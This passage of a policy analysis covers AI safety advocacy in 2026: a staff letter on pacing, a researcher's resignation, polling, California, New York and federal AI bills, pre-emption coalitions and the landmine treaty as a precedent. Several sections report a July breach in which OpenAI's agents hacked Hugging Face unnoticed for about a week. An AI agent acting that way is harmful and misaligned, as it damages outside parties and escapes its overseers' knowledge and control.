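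The letter probably achieved more by showing the signatories how many others agreed with them. An OpenAI researcher who privately favoured coordination might have assumed that rivals would never accept it, but after 28 July that researcher knew that hundreds of people at Anthropic and Google had publicly said they might. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the developer Thinking Machines, gave this kind of "common knowledge" as his reason for signing. Advocates can also quote the endorsements back to both companies if they later oppose a workable plan.

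An organisation that wants to copy the method should let people sign anonymously, since almost a quarter of the signatories at launch did so. It should also check that each person works where they claim to, because the pause letter first appeared with several false signatures, including one in the name of China's president.

### One researcher resigns

Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then, from July 2026, at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He also urged researchers at other companies to demand different conditions, and suggested pacing agreements between developers or a temporary ban on some advances, according to Yeni Şafak's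 *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended scaling policies in 2023, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that current models posed relatively little risk, but that he worried about future systems that could improve themselves. His reply mattered almost as much as the resignation, because Anthropic could no longer present Coxon as one unhappy employee with eccentric views.

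Coxon's posts had over 115 million views by the next day. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican in the House, asked for a special session on AI. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, wrote that Washington needed to wake up. Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He also arranged a private Senate briefing with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and METR's Ajeya Cotra, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*.

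The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from company staff, with comments from lawmakers who seldom push hard on AI. More Democrats than Republicans called for new rules.

### What the advocates caused and what the incidents caused

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a bill, which he justified by citing the breach, and Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. The staff letter appeared five days after that, so it cannot have prompted either bill. Altman also attributed his change of mood to the breach. He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026),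 and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

Congress moved in July because of the breach, but the FRONTIER Act resembled earlier state laws that safety organisations had promoted. These organisations also helped establish how serious the breach was. Without METR and Redwood Research, the public would have had to rely mostly on OpenAI and Hugging Face for an account of what the agents did.

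The letter's effects are harder to trace. "Pacing" became the usual word for slowing AI that summer. Altman used it in a podcast interview on the day the letter appeared, and Amodei put it in the title of his September essay. But Anthropic had been writing about pacing since June, so the non-profits may have borrowed the word from the company.

An earlier resignation gives a rough idea of how much the summer's events helped Coxon. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. PC Gamer mocked it as "vagueposting" and quoted an X user who called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre". Seven months later, Coxon, a less senior employee of the same company, caused a political stir with a similar warning. The newsletter Obsolete attributes the stronger reaction to the news that followed the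 Hugging Face breach, which seems largely right. However, Coxon also wrote more plainly than Sharma, accused two companies by name and gave an interview to the *Wall Street Journal*. These differences make it impossible to tell how far the same thread would have spread in February.

Much of what happened in Coxon's week was also already under way. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, but he asked about the July breach. California's governor signed a law on AI auditors the same day, but the legislature had already passed it. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, had said in July he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks. Coxon's most likely effect was to make more lawmakers take a public position, which their constituents can now hold them to.

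Coxon's resignation may also have affected Anthropic. Four days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress, giving as its first reason that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Amodei did not mention Coxon, but chief executives seldom credit an employee who has just denounced them, so the omission is only weak evidence that the resignation had no effect.

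### What the public thinks

Researchers who study AI's present harms have long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased hiring software. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their predictions in advance. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then reported how worried they were about different risks.

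The headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed capacity for worry about AI. But participants did not have to choose between the two kinds of risk, as editors with limited space and committees with limited time must, so the critics could still be right about newsrooms, legislatures and research funders.

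Most Americans support caution on AI when pollsters ask them about it. In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. The result is more convincing because Gallup's question mentioned this trade-off. The Pew Research Center found that half of respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, in a question that didn't mention policy. Two-thirds of Americans likewise told pollsters in 2026 that AI was moving too fast.

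Support for particular measures depends more on how the question is worded. In 2023 YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause on some AI development, depending on the phrasing. Rethink Priorities, a research group, worded its question about a pause more neutrally and found 51% in favour and 25% opposed. It thought the wording might explain the difference.

A few weeks later, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement. But when it asked the same people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, only 4% picked AI. People readily agree that AI could be catastrophic when someone suggests it, so a legislator who has seen only the 59% figure may overestimate how many votes depend on the issue.

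Advocates also combine poll answers in ways that make their cause look more popular. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2025 that 64% of Americans thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe with people who would never accept it. After Coxon's resignation, Sanders cited a poll as showing that Americans "overwhelmingly" wanted to ban superintelligence and to pause AI until there were clear safety standards. A pollster who described the downsides of a pause, or asked what should happen once the standards existed, might well find less agreement.

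### Promotion, fatigue and backlash

Some sceptics think warnings about AI help to sell it. AI companies have publicised the dangers themselves, and according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), critics see this as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. An investor who hears that a company's next model might be powerful enough to take over the world may also expect it to be very profitable.

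Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show that his forecast is right or that Anthropic gained nothing from the attention. Suspicion of a marketing motive is most reasonable when a chief executive signs a warning that contains no demands, as several did in May 2023, and much less reasonable when the speaker wants a rule that would cost the company money.

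Repeated warnings may also wear people out. Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" in the case for his bill, and readers who have seen many similar warnings may stop paying attention. The response to Coxon shows that this had not happened by September 2026, although it took a summer of alarming incidents to make people listen. Giving dates is a greater risk. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If they are still under control then, critics will quote him, even though he said only that it could happen. Advocates can limit the damage by saying in advance what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

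The backlash has reached the top of the American government. President Trump has dismissed the alarm as a "hoax", though he also signed the White House accord on safety measures. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, suggested that local opposition to data centres was "a Chinese psyop", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). This hostility predates the louder campaigning of 2026. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon were suggesting that some safety groups served their own interests or those of hidden billionaires.

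### The charge of a coordinated narrative

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed version of this accusation. It argued that effective altruists had used the Hugging Face breach, the staff letter and Coxon's resignation in a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown. It linked effective altruist organisations to Guidelight's leaders, Encode's donors, and the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the breach.

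Its evidence about Coxon is more specific. The *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers. Three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*.

This suggests that Coxon planned his announcement and that some people may have known about it beforehand. But journalists and their sources often agree on a publication time, and the Stanford Review offers no evidence that anyone paid Coxon or wrote his posts for him. Advocates also could not have arranged the breach that began the sequence, since OpenAI's own agents carried it out and OpenAI disclosed its part in it. The newspaper also wrongly describes *Pacing the Frontier* as a call to slow down, and names Jaan Tallinn as the current leader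 of the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded but Tegmark chairs.

The social and financial ties are largely real, and resemble those Ahmed and her colleagues described in 2024. But choosing a date, drafting a text and calling sympathetic reporters are ordinary parts of any campaign. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts that four days before the staff letter appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter in favour of open models.

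Organisers deceive their audience when, for example, they invent supporters, hide a sponsor or make claims they know to be false. A useful test is whether the audience would judge the message differently if it knew what the organisers had left out. Readers of a staff letter would probably want to know if a non-profit had drafted it or if the organisers had paid people to sign, but they would care much less that the organisers had chosen a particular day to release it.

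The staff letter meets this standard fairly well. The Decoder named both non-profits when the letter had just over 1,200 signatures, weeks before the Stanford Review presented their involvement as a discovery. The organisers could also have published who wrote the first draft, who funded the work, when it began and how they verified the anonymous signatories. People who resign in public could similarly say who helped them with the announcement, whether they still hold shares in the company and whether they have accepted another job.

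Such a note would take up half a page. It would answer the charge of concealment if the organisers published it on the first day, since the same facts look much worse when an opponent finds them six weeks later. It would not satisfy critics who object to the network's size or wealth, because their complaint is about who has influence.

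## Building coalitions to pass laws

A law needs a text, a legislator to introduce it, majorities in (usually) two chambers and an executive willing to sign it. Safety organisations do much of the work that legislators lack time for. They find a sponsor, supply a draft and recruit allies who want the bill for their own reasons. The coalition then agrees on the minimum all its members will accept and trades away other clauses for votes. If the bill passes, they have to defend it, because opponents can still fight it in court, in the next legislative session or at the federal level.

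### California's two attempts

In California, an outside group can be a bill's official sponsor, which means it helps write the text and organises support while a legislator introduces the bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced both SB 1047 and SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on incomes and corporate power, sponsored both bills. The third sponsor was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety for SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project, a small policy group, for SB 53.

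SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required a means of shutting the model down, a yearly outside audit and prompt reports of safety incidents.

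Supporters of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, had little else in common. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio feared catastrophe, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had been fighting studios over digital replicas, and Elon Musk owned a competing AI developer. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did eight of California's Democrats in Congress. Their best argument was that the threat of liability might stop Meta from publishing the open models that universities and start-ups relied on, since a developer cannot control what people do with a model they have downloaded.

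Wiener made large concessions that August, many at Anthropic's request. He dropped a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and largely prevented the attorney general from suing before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The other opponents still objected, since the amended bill made developers answerable for releasing a dangerous model. The bill passed both chambers comfortably, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, which could miss smaller dangerous ones and burden harmless uses of large ones.

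Newsom also asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders, so it was hard for the industry to dismiss the group as a front for safety advocates. The group's final report in June 2025 recommended incident reporting, whistleblower protection, outside assessment and openness about safety practices, but did not endorse any particular bill.

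Wiener began that year with a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Three weeks after the experts reported, he expanded it along the lines they had suggested. Besides requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, SB 53 makes them issue a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who report dangers. It does not ban the release of dangerous models or create new liability for the harm they cause.

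Trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress still opposed SB 53, and OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. The sponsors lost one important clause, which would have required outside audits from 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill in early September, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

The obvious reason SB 53 succeeded is that its duties were weaker, and the leading developers already did much of what it required. But the governor had just rejected one AI safety bill and also needed a reason to sign another, which his own expert group gave him. Nobody can say which mattered more. The sponsors could not have arranged the expert group, but they quickly built on its recommendations. After a veto, it makes sense to find out what the official who vetoed the bill has since agreed to in public.

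### What other states kept

Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman, initially wanted New York's RAISE Act to require outside audits as well as safety plans and incident reports. The legislature passed it in June 2025 without the audit requirement, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated away its ban on unsafe releases before signing it in December. Her changes also brought most of the text close to SB 53.

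| Bill | Main demands in its stronger versions | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | No release at unreasonable risk; shutdown capability; yearly outside audits; a new agency | Nothing |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Published frameworks; incident reports; whistleblower protection; outside audits from 2030 | Everything listed except the audits |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | No release at unreasonable risk; outside audits; fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million for repeated violations | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours; an oversight office; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
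| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Published safety and child protection plans; incident reports; a right for whistleblowers to sue | Nothing |

In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a bill on transparency and accountability for the largest models that may go further than earlier state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal FRONTIER Act lists third-party auditing among the functions on which states could not impose new duties, and says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Neither SB 53 nor the signed RAISE Act requires outside audits, so the mention of auditing probably reflects the Illinois bill.

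California returned to the subject on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed a separate law on AI auditors. A clause that sponsors give up in one session can therefore come back in another, especially if events have made it look more reasonable, as the Hugging Face breach in July did for outside checks. Nothing similar has happened to the ban on unsafe releases.

A bill can fail even when its sponsor belongs to the dominant party, as happened in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, got his AI bill, HB 286, through a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then told the state Senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Sponsoring it does not seem to have hurt Fiefia, who took 69.5% of the vote in a June primary against a sitting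 state senator. Among other sponsors of AI bills, Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026, while Bores lost a congressional primary in which AI groups spent heavily for and against him.

Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and later weakened it, apparently because xAI and the Justice Department had sued. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the state replaced the act with a notice-based version in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

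### Pre-emption brings the allies together

Federal pre-emption threatens all these laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Child-safety groups, unions, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Ted Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it would still leave children unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

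That vote is a poor measure of support for the moratorium. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium was bound to lose, and even Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it. Supporters of pre-emption soon tried other routes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state law.

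A harder test came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but this time safety organisations would have got something in return. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed outside organisations to check them twice a year, and violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day. CAISI would have received $100 million a year for three years, about ten times its present budget.

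Most of the organised safety movement opposed pre-emption. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. ARI had begun advertising against pre-emption in Trahan's home state before the draft appeared. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it did not justify limiting the states.

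Other opponents of the draft AI pre-emption bill had their own reasons. The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions called it a giveaway to the industry, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports. Chip Roy, a very conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a non-starter. Demand Progress, a left-wing campaign group, gathered more than 130 organisations behind a letter urging congressional leaders to reject the draft. The signatories named in the Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* include the service workers' union SEIU, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Biological Diversity. Another letter came from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states.

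Some campaigners overstated what the draft would do. Demand Progress warned that it would block state laws against sexual deepfakes and chatbots that harm children, but the text applied only to laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model and exempted rules on its use. State lawmakers argued more convincingly that companies would claim in court that many laws about use were really laws about development, and that a state might spend most of the three years fighting such a case even if it won.

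### Where the allies part

These groups all believe that AI companies should not write their own rules, and they want state legislatures to remain free to regulate AI. They do not need to agree on what those legislatures should do. A child-safety group wants rules for chatbots, a union wants protection from automated management, and many conservatives distrust both Silicon Valley and federal power. An organisation worried about catastrophe wants outside checks on frontier models. Each can oppose a moratorium on state AI laws without giving up anything it cares about.

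A legislative trade can benefit some coalition members more than others. Federal audits of frontier developers would be a large gain for people who fear that a model will escape control. They would do little for a parent whose child confides in a chatbot, and a promise to leave chatbot laws alone would give that parent nothing new. The June draft offered labour training grants and research on job losses, but unions evidently did not think this was enough.

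Leicht argues in *The Flood* that the safety organisations trapped themselves by joining a very broad alliance to defeat the 2025 moratorium, because they could not then accept a narrow safety deal without betraying most of their partners. He criticises ARI's advertisements for ignoring the draft's safety measures and linking pre-emption to murders and school shootings. A legislator who cares about frontier risks but disagrees with the alliance about copyright or labour may conclude that any new idea will be attacked. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and thinks it was never likely to pass. He accepts that waiting for a better offer is a reasonable bet, but wants other safety organisations to make different bets.

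The alliance has since tried to write down a minimum set of shared demands. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations sent the Senate a letter demanding that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards, that independent evaluation be compulsory, and that federal law be a floor that states can exceed. The letter says whistleblowers and child safety also deserve attention, but does not include them in the minimum.

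All four organisations that sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53 signed the letter, directly or through an affiliate. So did Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology. No trade union signed. One reason may be that the letter offered nothing specific to workers, though unions may have had many others.

Conservative groups have also appealed separately to Trump, in their own terms. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* describes a letter asking him to order mandatory testing before release. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a Tea Party organiser and dozens of pastors and local activists, alongside staff of the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI. The writers compared AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which the government already inspects. Separate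 letters allow allies to ask for similar things without using the same language or appearing together.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic and Encode both supported SB 53, but a year later Encode's Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's draft federal bill for displacing state law. Both organisations say they want regulation, so they disagree about what a federal law must contain to justify the loss of state powers.

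A single clause can change how emergency powers work. Anthropic's draft, as Wiblin described it, required a court's approval before the government could stop a dangerous training run. Under July's FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a 45-day order first, and the developer would then have to challenge it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. Developers have good reason to fear a mistaken or politically motivated order, but in a real emergency, a model could cause damage before the case reached court.

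The Center for AI Safety later accused Anthropic of trying to weaken state bills while claiming to support oversight. The dispute is partly about the purpose of amendments. Anthropic's public requests over SB 1047 weakened the bill, but they also led to the only favourable letter from a leading developer. Because allies may disagree about whether an amendment sabotages a bill or helps it pass, a coalition should decide beforehand which clauses it will not give up.

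### Congress since the election

In Senate negotiations, Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, discussed imposing a duty of care on developers and giving the federal government power to block unsafe models, while overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled and that there would be no committee action before the election.

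Democrats then won both chambers, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Many of them may have been more concerned about electricity bills than rogue models, since voters also approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

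On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The new one has "floor preemption", which would let state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. The September letter had asked for this. The campaign probably helped, given how directly ARI had targeted Trahan, but the election also reduced her need for Republican votes in the House.

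Lau and colleagues relay a report that Obernolte has not agreed to the change and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes the bill and everyone votes on the override, they will need 11 Republicans to reach 67 votes in the Senate and about 31 to reach 290 in the House. The coalition may therefore have obtained a better bill that cannot become law, though Leicht's critics can answer that the weaker bill was not becoming law either.

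Other efforts mostly concern who in Congress will lead on AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, but Senator Ted Cruz says taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Cruz does hope for common ground on catastrophic risk. As of 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on pre-emption or on which ideas would make it into a final bill.

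### The opponents' case

Companies that operate nationwide can face conflicting state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gives the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports Schruers's concern that states will define AI products differently. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

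Differing state laws are a serious problem for consumer products but have so far been a small one for frontier models, because New York deliberately copied much of California's text. The two states set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day one. The CCIA's claim that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 deserves less weight. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the association's own economist assumed that pre-emption would speed up adoption.

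Schruers adds that compliance weighs most heavily on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from states where compliance is difficult. Small businesses have fewer customers over whom to spread legal costs. Frontier laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting small companies. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would require continuous outside assessment only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The objection still has some force if the rules lead large developers to stop publishing models that small companies build on, as SB 1047's opponents predicted.

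Opponents also fear that Chinese developers will overtake American ones delayed by paperwork or court orders. Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition. Whether the argument works depends on what a law requires. Publishing a safety framework is unlikely to delay a model, whereas an emergency order is designed to delay one. A state's power to stop a release might also be used badly or for political ends. Advocates who want such powers have to explain why the danger justifies the delay, and they cannot answer these objections by pointing out that SB 53 is mild.

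Evidence was the weakest part of the advocates' case in 2024. No AI system had caused anything like the disasters that SB 1047 described, and Newsom said rules should rest on empirical evidence. The July 2026 breach changed this. Ten House members from both parties pointed out in a letter that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had hacked another company, as covered in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The incident is strong evidence for incident reporting and outside audits but weaker evidence that a model could kill thousands of people, and a legislator can reasonably support those measures while remaining unsure about a ban.

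NetChoice, another trade group, supported much of the June draft but warned that its "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. The draft's sponsors could meet that concern with strict confidentiality rules for auditors. The safety organisations would lose little from such rules as long as the auditors' conclusions stayed public.

### Briefing legislators without a bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to do most of this work in Washington with a small staff. It drafted a federal licensing system for frontier models, with outside audits and emergency powers, and held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years. By its own account, its edits were accepted in three draft bills, including one that strengthened a safety office. It ran out of money and closed in 2025.

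Former staff blame themselves and their funders. They say CAIP hired too fast, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. They also think donors preferred research, which is safer to fund and easier to measure, and set too high a bar for lobbying. They concede that they do not really know what CAIP achieved. Its four hundred meetings show effort, but offices that were friendly in meetings did not necessarily introduce legislation.

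In Britain, ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a public statement in favour of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Its staff write to members of all parties and explain in a short meeting that many experts fear extinction from superintelligent AI. They had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025. By that December, the campaign counted over 100 supporters from the Commons, the Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. One was Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

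A signature is better evidence of support than a meeting, because constituents and journalists can remind the signatory of it, but a backbencher risks almost nothing by signing. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, before most of these briefings, and Britain still has no frontier AI law. The government controls most of Parliament's timetable, so a hundred supporters outside it can ask questions and embarrass ministers but can rarely pass a bill. ControlAI has shown that it can talk plainly about extinction and still win politicians' support. To get a law, it still needs a minister to sponsor a bill, as Wiener did in California.

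## Working through smaller governments and international forums

An organisation that cannot influence its own government can ask another government to try to do so. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes how local activists blocked by their government turn to international non-profits, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on whoever is responsible.

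Argentina is a classic case. After the 1976 coup, families of people the military had abducted could get no help from the courts at home. They took their evidence to Amnesty International and the US government. The United States cut military aid and delayed export credits, and the junta admitted inspectors from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights.

Keck and Sikkink thought such campaigns work best when activists have contacts abroad who trust their information and when outsiders can grasp the issue quickly. Issues are easiest to grasp when they involve physical harm to vulnerable people and a short, clear causal chain links the harm to whoever is responsible. The target must also want something that the outside government can withhold, or care about that government's opinion.

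An American AI safety organisation will find the last condition the hardest to meet. The United States had leverage over Argentina's generals because they wanted American credit and weapons, but no smaller country has similar leverage over the United States.

*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns started by international non-profits, instead of local activists, when the non-profits meet an obstacle in international policy. Much international work on AI safety looks more like this. A politician in Ottawa or Berlin may reasonably ask whom a campaign represents if its main purpose is to change a decision in San Francisco.

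### How the landmine campaign left the room

Six non-profits started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. They first sought a ban through the 1980 Convention on Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block it. The convention's review conference closed on 3 May 1996 with somewhat tighter rules on mines, although more than 40 states already wanted to ban anti-personnel mines.

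Maslen and Herby, who were both in the Red Cross delegation at the final negotiations, describe what followed in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998). Canada invited the governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa that October, and about 50 came. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The campaign and the Red Cross supported him at once, but most of the governments had not expected his challenge.

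A core group of committed governments from several regions began to meet informally. Austria circulated a draft within weeks and revised it during the talks. The United States preferred the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which included China and Russia but also worked by consensus. The United States joined the new process only in August 1997.

By then the organisers had limited voting at the final conference, in Oslo in September, to governments that endorsed a declaration in favour of a complete ban. At Brussels in June, 97 of the 156 governments present had signed it. Everyone else, including the campaign and the Red Cross, was an observer. A two-thirds majority could decide any point on which consensus failed.

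The two organisations still affected the text. The 1996 rules covered mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, which let a government claim that a mine had some other main purpose. Both organisations asked negotiators to delete "primarily". Governments were about evenly divided at first, but Austria removed the word from its second draft and it was never restored.

In Oslo the United States asked for exceptions for Korea and for anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-vehicle mines. The other governments refused both. In December, 14 months after Axworthy's speech, 121 governments signed the treaty without the United States.

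The campaigners also had some luck. Maslen and Herby credit the South African chairman, Jakob Selebi, and the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. She had campaigned against landmines and died the day before the Oslo conference opened.

### What the ban changed outside its membership

The United States, China and Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. The treaty was only partly responsible, because Congress had stopped American exports in 1992 and China and Russia had restricted some of theirs by 1996, though the campaign against mines was already pressing governments in those years.

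American policy on using the mines has changed with the presidency. Barack Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Biden then sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that Trump lifted the limit again in 2025. According to the campaign's latest report, American forces may have used the Gator system to scatter anti-vehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. Gator is the kind of mixed system that the United States had wanted exempted in Oslo.

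The norm has weakened among members too. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all near Russia, have become the first countries to leave the treaty. They left despite concern from more than 100 Nobel laureates and a petition signed by 80,000 Europeans. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines. Ukraine, still a member, is making and using mines.

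Even so, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 countries still bound by the treaty, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. Based on figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), about half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. The ban seems to have held best where governments had little use for mines, and five governments left the treaty when they came to believe they needed them.

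### Why AI training is harder to ban

Landmines met Keck and Sikkink's conditions almost perfectly. Surgeons could show photographs of children who had lost legs, and the cause was obvious. A campaign about superintelligence has to describe future victims of a system that nobody has built.

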